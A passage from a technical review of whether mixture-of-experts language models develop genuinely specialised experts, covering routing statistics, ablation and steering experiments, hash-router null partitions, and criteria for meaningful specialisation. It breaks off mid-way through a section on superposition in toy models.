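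If 80% of an expert's tokens are code, compared with 40% across the layer, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two token mixes is about 0.125 bits, out of a maximum of 1. A score that looks low can therefore reflect a strong preference.

A rarely used expert can score much higher by chance. Suppose an expert has no preference at all but has received only two tokens. If both happen to come from legal text, its shares are (0, 1, 0) and its score is 0.49. Averaged over every possible pair of tokens, the expected score is 0.28, more than twice that of expert 1. Herbst and colleagues correct for this by simulating a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from the layer's average, and subtracting its expected score:

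corrected score = JSD(expert, layer) − expected JSD(random expert, layer)

With three domains and 1,000 tokens, the correction is only about 0.0004. It grows with the number of categories, because each category then contains fewer tokens. An expert that received 10,000 random tokens from 5,000 equally common categories would score about 0.12.

The choice of categories also affects the result. Herbst and colleagues let an algorithm group OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens. These are the corrected scores for the two experts described above:

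| Expert | Kind of specialisation | 10 clusters | 100 clusters | 1,000 clusters | 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | Routing | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| LaTeX brackets | Functional | 0.049 | 0.136 | 0.294 | 0.349 |
| Name fragments | Routing | 0.112 | 0.165 | 0.186 | 0.176 |
| Name fragments | Functional | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.091 | 0.130 |

An expert that handles closing brackets hardly seems specialised when a study divides its data into ten clusters, because closing brackets make up a small part of any broad category. Two studies that use different categories can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same expert.

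### Comparing the experts that two texts use

A simpler method starts from the texts. It lists the k experts that each text uses most in a layer and counts how many are not shared:

difference = k − |top-k(A) ∩ top-k(B)|

*MoEXViz* (2026), which presents a tool for visualising routing, applies this to biomedical and legal prompts. In the final layer, six of the top eight experts differed between the two domains in OLMoE, and two of the top six in DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Two sets of eight drawn at random from OLMoE's 64 experts would differ by seven on average, so the OLMoE result is little evidence of specialisation until someone shows that two samples of legal text share many more experts than a legal and a biomedical sample do. With only five prompts per domain, a few unusual prompts could also change which experts reach the top eight.

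The same idea works for single tokens. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the experts that process "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank". It uses the Jaccard overlap, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 14.3 per cent at each of the first two routing steps and 33.3 per cent at the third. For example, two sets of four experts that share one have an overlap of 1/7, or 14.3 per cent. Context clearly changed how this model routed the word, though one word is only an illustration.

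Mutual information summarises a whole layer in one number. It measures how much knowing a token's domain d helps to predict its expert e:

I = Σ p(e,d) log₂( p(e,d) / (p(e) p(d)) )

Suppose a layer has two experts and receives equal amounts of code and law. If one expert takes all the code and the other all the law, I is 1 bit. If each takes half the code and half the law, I is 0. The load is even in both cases, so an even load does not rule out specialisation. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports trained models whose experts had balanced loads overall but were used differently in different domains.

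### A test with known rules

None of these scores shows whether a model has found the right division, because nobody has a list of the separate jobs that language requires. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by inventing the data. In one of their tasks, a model receives two random inputs and a label c that specifies a rule. Each rule combines the inputs with different weights:

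y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

A task has R equally common rules, and the model has R modules, so the ideal is one module per rule. Mittal and colleagues measure two ways of falling short of it. Collapse means that some modules go unused. If p(m) is the average weight that the model gives to module m, the score for the least-used module is

C = 1 − R × min p(m)

A companion score measures under-use across all the modules. Poor specialisation means that modules do not match rules, and one score for it is based on mutual information:

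S = 1 − I(module; rule) / log₂ R

Both scores are 0 in the ideal case. If four modules all contribute equally to four rules, C is still 0 but S is 1. If two modules handle one rule each, a third handles the other two rules, and the fourth never runs, C is 1 and S is 0.25.

Two further measures check the match. Alignment is the distance between the table of module use per rule and the nearest table that gives every rule its own module. Adaptation tests whether a module's share of the work falls when a rule becomes rarer.

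Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 small models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Models built with the correct division of rules among modules won most of the comparisons. Models that had to learn the division did only slightly better than a single undivided network. Their modules matched the rules better than chance, but far from perfectly. Collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules increased. Letting the model choose modules by the rule label alone helped only a little.

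This is evidence against the first premise of the interpretability claim, that divisions between modules come to match divisions between functions. Ordinary training did not find a correct division, even though one would have reduced the error. However, the models were very small and had no load-balancing loss, which Mittal and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy.

### Causal tests

Routing statistics are correlations. To find out what an expert contributes, researchers have to intervene in the model.

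| Test | Procedure | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove an expert and test the model | The model relies on that expert for whatever got worse |
| Double dissociation | Remove expert A, then expert B instead, and test tasks a and b each time | A matters for a and B for b |
| Forced routing | Make the router use an expert that it would not have picked | The expert can help with a task, or interfere with it |
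| Expert subset alone | Run a few experts and switch off the rest | Those experts are enough, together with the parts that stay on |

Ablation can show that an expert is important without showing that it is specialised. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) study a 2-billion-parameter model with one shared expert per layer, which runs on every token and so has no routing specialisation. When they disabled it and ran one more ordinary expert in its place, the prediction loss on a broad collection of text rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so the model clearly needed the shared expert, but for text in general rather than for a particular kind.

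A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is more fragile than the other. Suppose a model scores 80 on both mathematics and law, and removing expert A lowers mathematics to 50 and law to 79. Any damage might hurt mathematics more, because a single wrong step spoils the answer. But if removing expert B leaves mathematics at 79 and lowers law to 50, then damage does not always hurt mathematics more.

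The nearest result to a double dissociation in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model comes from Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*. They identified experts that run much more often on non-English text than on English, and others that run much more often on mathematical or medical text than on general text. At a strict enough threshold, no expert in any of four models belonged to both groups. They relate this to the separation Mahowald and colleagues proposed between formal and functional competence. This finding concerns routing, though, and showing a double dissociation requires removing experts.

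Bandarkar and colleagues found that switching off many language experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, did little harm to performance. Switching off task experts in the middle layers, or language experts in the early and late layers, caused large drops. These results distinguish the roles of layers more clearly than the roles of individual experts.

Running a subset of experts alone tests whether a few are enough. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, which normally runs six of 64 routed experts per token in addition to its shared experts. Keeping just the routed expert with the highest weight raised perplexity by only about 5 per cent. In some layers, the resulting hidden state had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. The perplexity result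 is the stronger evidence, because both hidden states include the same residual stream and would be similar even if the experts' outputs were not.

In *Specialization through Collaboration*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that specialisation may be better tested in groups of experts than in single experts. They found groups of experts across layers that activate together and correspond to functions such as mathematical reasoning or syntax. They used these groups to decide which experts to keep, and removed up to half of a model's experts with little loss in performance. If abilities belong to groups, deleting experts one at a time will understate how specialised the model is.

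### Steering mathematics in other languages

Bandarkar and colleagues also used a mild form of forced routing to test whether experts that matter for mathematics in English can help in other languages. They had first compared how models route translations of the same text, and found that routing for other languages differed most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle ones. In the middle layers, routing was generally closest to English for the languages in which the model performed best.

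This suggested that a model does worse in some languages partly because it fails to use experts that it already has. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues did the following:

1. For each expert, they measured how often it ran on English mathematics problems and subtracted how often it ran on general English text.
2. They selected the middle-layer experts with the largest differences. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this gave 22 experts.
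3. While the model solved problems in other languages, they raised these experts' router scores by half a standard deviation of all the scores for that token.

The third step may not change which experts the router picks. In a layer with two active experts and router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, it would raise the third expert's score from 0 to about 0.6, which is still too low for the router to pick it.

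The paper's leading example is Bengali, where accuracy on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, rose from 77.6 to 82.4 per cent. The paper's detailed results put the final figure at 79.6 per cent, a gain of five problems instead of twelve. The averages over ten languages other than English are more informative. Accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent in Qwen3, from 57.5 to 58.9 in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9 to 71.5 in GPT-OSS-20B, which needed stronger forcing. Thai, however, fell from 84.8 to 80.4 per cent in Qwen3.

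A similar experiment with medical questions produced gains of about one point. The gains depended on the choice of layers, and intervening slightly outside the middle region made performance worse. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the strength and the selection threshold for each model, which may account for part of these small gains.

Still, Bandarkar and colleagues selected the experts using only English text, and performance rose in other languages, so these experts' contribution to mathematics is not tied to English. It remains unclear whether the experts contribute only to mathematics. The study tested the steering of mathematics experts on mathematics and of medical experts on medicine, which doesn't show how steering affects other abilities.

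### Domain and driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, measured routing and causal effects separately in three models. Their "domain experts" are those that the router selects often and with confidence on a given kind of text. The score is

S = (1 − H) × A

where A is the fraction of inputs on which the expert runs and H is a measure of the router's uncertainty about it. The formula looks at one domain at a time, so an expert that runs constantly on everything also scores high. Only a comparison across domains can show a preference.

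Their "driver experts" are those with the most influence on the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues disturb an expert's router score by one unit and measure how far the distribution of predicted tokens moves:

effect = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities of token t before and after the change. Driver experts had most of their influence in the middle layers and tended to activate on words such as "what" and "because", while domain experts responded more to subject vocabulary such as "treaty" and "hypertension".

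Hu and colleagues then weakened each group by multiplying its router scores by a factor such as 0.8. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics problems and on recognising emotions in television dialogue.

| Model | Task | Unchanged | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Mathematics | 80.1 | 78.1 | 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Mathematics | 84.6 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
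| Qwen-MoE | Mathematics | 81.2 | 80.4 | 75.0 |
| Mixtral | Emotions | 51.4 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Emotions | 60.8 | 55.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-MoE | Emotions | 61.3 | 54.2 | 50.3 |

Weakening driver experts did more damage than weakening domain experts in all six cases. On the broader MMLU test, the losses were about two points or less, and domain experts mattered slightly more in two of the three models. Strengthening domain experts raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points, and strengthening driver experts raised it by 3.0. Taken at face value, the results mean that the experts a router favours on some text are often not the ones that most affect the answer.

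For each of the three models, Hu and colleagues report the same mathematics accuracy after strengthening domain experts as after strengthening driver experts, which suggests a copying error. Their baseline of 84.6 per cent for DeepSeek-MoE on GSM8K is also puzzling, because Dai and colleagues reported 18.8 per cent for the 16-billion-parameter model on the same problems. Hu and colleagues measured each group's effect only on its own task, so the experiment shows that these experts are important but not that they are causally specialised.

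### The dispute over topics

In 2024, studies of four open models appeared to disagree about what experts specialise in. The models are now old and small, but the disagreement illustrates how much findings about specialisation depend on the measure used.

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, measured specialisation by counting how often each of Mixtral's eight experts ran on text from different sources. The proportions were nearly the same for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles, although they had expected to find experts for such subjects. Only a collection of artificial mathematics problems differed slightly. They did find patterns in individual tokens. Indentation in code, for example, always went to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also shared an expert more often than the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. In a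 middle layer, 24 to 28 per cent of tokens had the same first-choice expert as the token before.

*OpenMoE* (2024) also found that routing differed little between subjects in a model with 32 experts, although some experts received more tokens from particular human languages. The strongest pattern was that a given token nearly always went to the same few experts, whatever the context. One expert received "can", "will" and "would", and another received "have", "has" and "had". These routing patterns formed very early in training and hardly changed afterwards.

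The other two models, DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE, gained a reputation for domain specialisation, and Herbst and colleagues cite both as evidence for it. But Dai and colleagues defined specialisation as "non-overlapping and focused knowledge" and tested it by disabling the experts that the router ranked highest for each token. DeepSeekMoE's error rose more than that of a conventional mixture-of-experts model with the same initial error. This shows that DeepSeekMoE's experts were harder to replace, but they could have divided the work by subject or in any other way.

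OLMoE measured the fraction of a domain's tokens for which each expert was among the top k. Chaudhari and colleagues applied the same measure to DeepSeekMoE, where an expert with no preference would run on 6/64, or 9.4 per cent, of tokens. On each kind of text, a few experts ran far more often than that and most showed little preference. A researcher could therefore report that domain specialisation was present or absent, depending on which experts they emphasised.

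OLMoE also fits the account that experts specialise in tokens rather than domains. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) notes that OLMoE's developers, like OpenMoE's, found that the same token often goes to the same expert regardless of context. Specialisation by token is compatible with specialisation by domain because subjects differ in their tokens. In OpenMoE, code and mathematics both favoured expert 21, apparently because that expert received "=" and line breaks, which are common in both. The same routing data looks like a preference for a domain or for certain tokens, depending on whether researchers sort it by subject or by token.

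Averages over whole texts can also hide specialised experts. Suppose a layer has 64 equally used experts, one active per token, and receives equal amounts of medical and legal text. One expert processes only medical terms, another processes only legal terms, and the other 62 treat both subjects alike. A chart of expert use would be 97 per cent identical for the two subjects, so a reader would probably see no topic pattern. Yet because the medical expert receives only medical text, its divergence from the layer average is 0.31, the highest possible with two equal subjects. Jiang and colleagues measured how each subject's tokens were spread over the experts, which can miss such an expert. Mixtral was also unlikely to have one, because it has only eight experts and a roughly even load, so each must process a large share of all text.

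Models can differ in specialisation even when measured the same way. *OpenMoE* examined the routing of individual tokens in OpenMoE, DeepSeek-MoE and Mixtral, and found that tokens went to fixed experts in the first two but not in Mixtral. The paper suggests that Mixtral's developers may have built its experts from copies of an existing dense model, which would leave the experts similar to one another and already sensitive to context.

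## How a meaningful division differs from an arbitrary one

Any rule that sends different tokens to different experts will make the experts differ, because each expert learns from the tokens it receives. Even if the rule assigned tokens at random, a researcher could later find something distinctive about every expert. To show that a division is meaningful, a researcher has to compare it with a null partition, which is a division made without regard to meaning.

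### Routing by hash or by chance

Researchers create null partitions in several ways. A hash router applies a fixed formula to each token's number in the vocabulary, so "river" and "seven" might always go to expert 17. A frozen random router keeps its random starting values while the rest of the model trains. In a trained model, researchers who delete a chosen set of experts can also delete a random set of the same size for comparison.

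Hash routing assigns tokens to experts arbitrarily, yet it can score high on specialisation. Suppose it divides the vocabulary among 64 experts with equal loads. Measured over individual tokens, each expert's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the layer average is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. Grouping related tokens into categories first, as Herbst and colleagues did, would lower the score, because hashing scatters each category across many experts.

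An arbitrary division can also produce a good model. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) trained models on Reddit discussions with 64 experts in one layer and one expert active per token. They varied only the rule that assigned tokens to experts and compared the models by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Assignment rule | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model, same computation) | 24.90 |
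| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| Similar tokens to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Learned router, as in the Switch Transformer | 23.65 |
| Random expert, fixed for each token | 23.22 |
| Similar tokens to different experts | 23.17 |
| Random expert, adjusted to even out the load | 23.16 |

Random assignment beat both the learned router and the rule that grouped similar tokens together, which is the division a person would find easiest to name. Roller and colleagues suggest that the hard part of prediction is telling similar tokens apart, and that giving those tokens separate parameters helps. Assignment by position was no better than having no experts at all, so an expert does need to see the same tokens repeatedly, though which tokens it sees mattered much less.

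Learned routing did better than hashing in some of the other experiments, including one with 16 experts in each of five layers, where it scored 23.00 and hashing scored 23.21 (lower is better). The largest models had 4.5 billion parameters, and routers have improved since 2021.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared routing designs in models of about 80 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. Each layer had 1,024 single-neuron experts. In some of the five layouts, the router picked 12 experts at once, while in others it picked a few, updated the hidden state and picked again. Over 15 training runs, perplexity ranged only from 33.93 to 34.72, and a statistical test confirmed that the layouts were equivalent to within one point. A standard linear router did better, at 32.76, but it had five times as many routing parameters. Giving one of the five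 layouts as many routing parameters as the linear router closed two thirds of the gap.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also tried null partitions, in one run each. A frozen random router scored 35.03 and a hash router 36.04, which they describe as a graceful decline. Their hash depended on a token's position, an approach that had also failed for Roller and colleagues. A dense model with the same computation per token and far fewer parameters scored 34.49, better than either router, and the five learned layouts scored about the same as the dense model. Because these models gain so little from having experts, they are a weak test of whether it matters how the experts are divided.

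Hash routing is now used at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, whose first few layers assign each token by a hash of its vocabulary number. These layers replaced dense ones in the previous model, so the design does not show that hashing would match a learned router there. Still, some experts in a leading open model now have arbitrary contents by construction. If one of them seems to be used more often on legal text, the reason is that some of its tokens happen to be common there.

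A meaningful division can still be the best one for prediction. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) tested routing on text with a sensible division known in advance, using Wikipedia in eight languages chosen for their different scripts. The layer had 32 experts with four active, so each language could have four of its own. Forcing every token to its language's experts gave the worst result, because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language. Forcing only the half of the tokens most typical of one language, and letting the router place the rest, gave a lower prediction error than any learned router they tried. They also warn that routing methods that perform alike in small models can behave differently in large ones, which is a reason not to extend Ternovtsii and Bilak's result to models thousands of times larger.

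A model can predict text well whether its experts are divided randomly, by language or in some way in between, so good performance is not evidence that the experts correspond to functions.

### Routing as geometry

If arbitrary divisions work so well, it may seem surprising that learned routers so often send related text to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation that doesn't require the router to have learned anything about topics:

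1. The router multiplies each hidden state by a matrix P. The scores of two tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂ therefore differ by P(h₁ − h₂).
2. If the two hidden states are close together, this difference is small, so the tokens receive nearly the same scores.
3. The layer picks experts by score, so tokens with similar hidden states mostly get the same experts.
4. Earlier layers produced the hidden states. Whatever the tokens at one expert have in common was already present before the router acted.

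They conclude that specialisation comes from the way a model arranges its hidden states and not from the routing itself.

Their Proposition 1 makes the second step precise:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

Π keeps the few directions along which hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. The length of a vector v is ‖v‖, and ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along the main directions. The final term is usually negligible because hidden states vary little in the remaining directions.

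In a simplified case, hidden states have two coordinates and vary almost entirely along the first. The router has three experts, with weight rows (3, 1), (0, 2) and (−4, 0), so it stretches differences along the first coordinate by √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5. If two hidden states differ by (0.2, 0.01), the first term of the bound is 5 × 0.2 = 1 and the final term is about 0.02. The two sets of scores can therefore be at most about 1.02 apart, and the actual distance is about 1.01.

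Whether 1.02 is small depends on how close the experts' scores are. The two tokens are certain to get the same experts only if, for one of them, the last expert chosen outscores the first one rejected by more than √2 times the bound, or about 1.45. If the gap is smaller, even very similar tokens can get different experts.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that different hidden states receive different scores, only that similar ones receive similar scores. Two very different hidden states can receive the same scores because most of the ways in which vectors with thousands of coordinates can differ have no effect on the output of a router with 64 rows. In all five trained models that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick examined, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states. They describe similarity of hidden states as both necessary and sufficient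 for similar expert use, but these results support only the claim that it is sufficient.

A topic pattern proves little about the router, because a random router can produce one too. Suppose a layer has two experts and its router's matrix is filled with random numbers. The router's choice then depends only on which side of a randomly placed plane a hidden state falls. The chance that the plane separates two hidden states is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If the hidden states of mathematical tokens point in roughly one direction and those of tokens in poems point 60 degrees away, the plane has a one in three chance of separating a mathematical token from a poetic one. It has only a one in 36 chance of separating two mathematical tokens 5 degrees apart. A layer with 64 experts has many such planes, and some of them are almost certain to fall between mathematics and poetry.

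A researcher who examined this layer would find one expert that receives mostly mathematics and another that receives mostly poetry. If the experts then trained on these tokens, the first would probably become better at mathematics. But the router was never trained, so the division does not reflect anything it learned. A topic pattern is evidence of what a router has learned only if it is stronger than the pattern a random matrix produces from the same hidden states.

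Trained routers differ from random ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified model, that a load-balancing loss pushes the router to ignore any direction that all hidden states share, because that direction would send every token to the same experts. They observed this effect in GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with such a loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, which balanced its load without one. Routing was also less decisive when the tokens in a text were shuffled or reversed. Training therefore affects where the router divides the space of hidden states, but neither finding implies that it divides the space by topic.

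### Tests of whether routing follows content

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then looked for cases in which routing and content come apart.

In the first case, 60 language models wrote solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. Researchers ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and recorded, for each solution, the smallest set of experts that did 80 per cent of the processing. For solutions to the same problem by different writers, these sets overlapped by about 60 per cent. The overlap was no higher than for one writer's solutions to different problems, and much lower than for one writer's two attempts at the same problem. The routing depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on the problem.

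The test used only competition mathematics, so the result is compatible with a group of mathematics experts that serves all 30 problems. It counts against finer divisions, such as one expert for geometry and another for probability. The 60 per cent overlap is also hard to interpret on its own, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets that each contain half of the experts overlap by 33 per cent, and two that each contain three quarters overlap by 60 per cent.

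In the second case, the model Ling-mini used nearly the same experts to read both requests in a pair. One pair asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. When the model wrote its answers, its choice of experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts did not predict which. A researcher who records routing only on prompts could therefore miss most of the variation.

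The third case was in the late layers of GPT-OSS-20B, where the model used the same experts for a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick deleted all but 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping those the model used most for a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10 per cent. The deleted experts did matter, though, because the error rose substantially when the text also included the model's answers.

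Late layers may prepare the output more than they represent the input. GPT-OSS begins its answers in much the same way whatever the question, so its late hidden states look alike across questions until the answer is under way. ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning, showed no comparable effect. This similarity therefore occurs only in some models, but measuring at an unrepresentative moment is a risk with any model.

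### Meaningful space, arbitrary borders

Routing can still be meaningful if the geometry argument is right. If earlier layers put mathematics in one region of the space and poetry in another, a router that sorts tokens by region will also sort them by subject. A row of the router's matrix could also point along one of the single-concept directions that sparse autoencoders find. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick themselves found that hidden states differed more between mathematical and general web texts than between texts from the same collection, and that the experts used differed correspondingly.

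The reply refutes the claim that specialisation is an illusion, but it doesn't establish that each expert is a natural unit. If a square grid is laid over a map, some squares will be wet and others dry. That difference is real, but the grid lines don't follow the climate. Similarly, an expert might receive mostly medical tokens while the border between it and the next expert splits medicine at an arbitrary point.

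Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in six models, as reported in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They scored each neuron in each expert by how much it added to the layer's output, taking the expert's routing weight into account. For each of nine kinds of text, such as code or multiple-choice medical questions, they selected the top-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer, then repeated the selection on new text of the same kind.

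Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons. Different kinds of text shared 15 to 24 per cent, and random sets would share 6.25 per cent. A stricter random baseline kept the number of neurons from each expert but chose them at random within it. The real overlap exceeded this baseline's by 22 to 40 percentage points, so the pattern depends on more than which experts run.

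Zhou and colleagues then took the neurons selected for only one kind of text and checked which experts held them. For each kind, 13 to 23 per cent of experts held more than their expected share, and those experts together held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons. On new text, the same experts received a larger share of the routing for their own kind than for other kinds. The difference was 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE. However, most experts contained neurons for several kinds of text.

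Part of the match between neurons and routing comes from the scoring method, which gives higher scores to neurons in experts that run more often. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, the typical correlation fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but it stayed positive in every model. So the models organise computation by subject, but the borders between experts follow that organisation only loosely. This counts against the first premise of the interpretability claim, that module boundaries become functional boundaries.

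### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) pose a bigger challenge to specialisation by subject in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They argue that a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, does most of the processing for every subject. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains.

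For each layer, they listed the k experts with the highest average routing weight in each domain, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. An expert was eligible for the committee if it made the list in more than 80 per cent of the domains. They then chose the eligible experts with the best combination of high and steady rank.

The lists for different domains had an average overlap of 0.87 in all three models. In the layers presented as representative, committees of two to five experts took between 30 and 70.5 per cent of the routing weight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had committees too, although it already has two shared experts for common material. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to committee members whatever the subject, while technical terms were spread over many experts.

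The choice of token may explain much of this. Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing at the last token of each question. Late hidden states tend to reflect the coming output, which at that point is an answer letter whether the subject is law or chemistry. Early hidden states depend mostly on the token itself, and multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same one. If the geometry argument is right, routing should overlap heavily across subjects in both early and late layers.

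As a check, Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, which they sorted into four language groups. They again found small committees, but with mostly different members. In the 14 layers with published results for both kinds of text, the MMLU committees have 32 members in total, and only eight of these are also in the web-text committee for the same layer. Chance would give about one, so the two divisions are related, but committee membership still depends on the input, since three quarters of the MMLU members are absent from the web-text committees.

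Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to 12 per cent for an early layer, 9 per cent for a middle layer and 3 per cent for a late layer. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38 per cent. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so blocking the committee disrupted the process of answering and did not just remove knowledge. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts that run equally often. Without that control, the experiment shows that the model needs its busiest experts, which would probably be true of any division.

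The study shows that two prompts on different subjects can rely on largely the same experts at a given token. Those experts may still be specialised in something other than subject, such as handling question words or the start of an answer.

### Criteria for a genuine specialisation

These disputes suggest five criteria for deciding whether a module has a function of its own.

1. **The division beats a null partition.** The same measurement gives a clearly weaker result for a hashed or random router, or for random experts that run equally often.
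2. **It recurs across training seeds.** A seed is the number that determines a model's random starting values. If a second run with a different seed divides the work differently, the first division was at least partly an accident.
3. **It has selective causal effects.** Removing the module damages the function in its label and leaves others alone.
4. **It predicts behaviour on new data.** Someone who knows the label can say in advance when the module will run and what it will do.
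5. **Its description covers most of what the module does.** A label drawn from the module's strongest examples has to hold for its ordinary activity as well.

No single criterion is enough to show that a division is meaningful. Each expert in a hashed layer receives exactly the tokens on its list, so its routing is perfectly predictable, even in new text, and the list completely describes its input. But a different hash would have worked equally well, and the list has no theme that a person could use to guess what the expert does.

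*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, the companion to Ternovtsii and Bilak's study, gives a favourable example from the same small models. One middle-layer expert has the label "geographic" because of the words its output promotes.

The comparison with a null partition is weak. Blocking the geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 per cent on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. But only about a dozen of the layer's 1,024 experts run on each token, so a random expert is almost always inactive anyway. A fair comparison would block another expert that was active on the same prompt. An even better test would repeat the experiment in a model with a frozen random router, to see whether its experts have equally selective effects.

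The evidence on recurrence covers experts in general, not this one. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained models with two seeds and matched each expert to its closest counterpart in the other model by comparing the 20 words each promotes most. The average overlap was 0.15 in one layout and 0.13 in another, or about five shared words out of 20. They report this as about 500 times the random level, but their random level is for a single pair of experts, while the measured overlap is for the best match among 1,024. The best of 1,024 random lists would usually share one word, for an overlap of about 0.03. Experts therefore match across seeds about five times better than chance, but they share far too few words to count as the same expert.

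The causal evidence is better. Replacing the expert's output vector cut the probability of geographic words by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. Blocking the expert was probably less selective, because the model's predictions changed more than a 23 per cent fall in one category would normally explain. The same test on experts labelled "cardinal" (number words) and "discourse" (words such as "moreover") had almost no effect, mainly because the router seldom chose those experts for the test prompts.

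The label also predicts how the expert affects the model's output. Steering the router towards the geographic expert raised the probability of geographic words on 35 of 39 prompts, including some on unrelated subjects, with a median rise of 56 per cent.

The expert's label is based on the words it promotes most, so it is unknown how much of its other activity concerns places. Few other experts in the model could be labelled as clearly, even by their most promoted words. In a manual inspection, the ten most promoted words fell into a single category for about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts and mixed several themes for 65 per cent. Each of these experts is a single neuron, so a full-sized expert with hundreds or thousands of neurons is likely to be harder to describe.

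Most studies of experts test routing on new text or the effects of deletion. Far fewer test recurrence or coverage. Testing recurrence means training the same model at least twice, which is expensive at the sizes that matter most, and developers usually release only one version. Testing coverage takes no extra training, but a researcher has to check the label against passages on which the expert is only moderately active, where a neat description is most likely to fail.

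## Whether sparse routing makes experts easier to interpret

Even if the borders between experts are partly arbitrary, the contents of an expert could still be easier to read than a layer of a dense model. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The router sends each expert only some of the tokens, so an expert meets fewer kinds of input than a dense layer does.
2. Fewer kinds of input call for fewer features, so the expert has less need for superposition.
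3. With less superposition, each neuron can respond to a single concept.
4. An expert that consists of such neurons and receives related inputs does one job that a person can name.

The sizes of real models make the start of this argument plausible. OLMo-1B, a dense model from the same family as OLMoE, has 8,192 feed-forward neurons in each layer. OLMoE also runs 8,192 neurons per layer on each token, but its router picks them from 65,536, split into 64 experts of 1,024 each. Suppose each model represents 80,000 features per layer. The dense model has about ten features per neuron. If OLMoE's experts divide the features without overlap, OLMoE has about 1.2. If every expert has its own copy of the same 500 grammar features, the figure rises to 1.7, so this duplication weakens the effect but doesn't cancel it.

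The later steps are less secure. A layer without superposition can still have polysemantic neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction. For example, two neurons can store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but each neuron responds to both. And an expert whose 1,024 neurons each track an unrelated concept has no single function. The last step therefore depends on the router sending each expert related inputs.

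### Superposition in toy models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the link between experts and superposition in toy models. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. An expert compresses the list into m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

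h = W x

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

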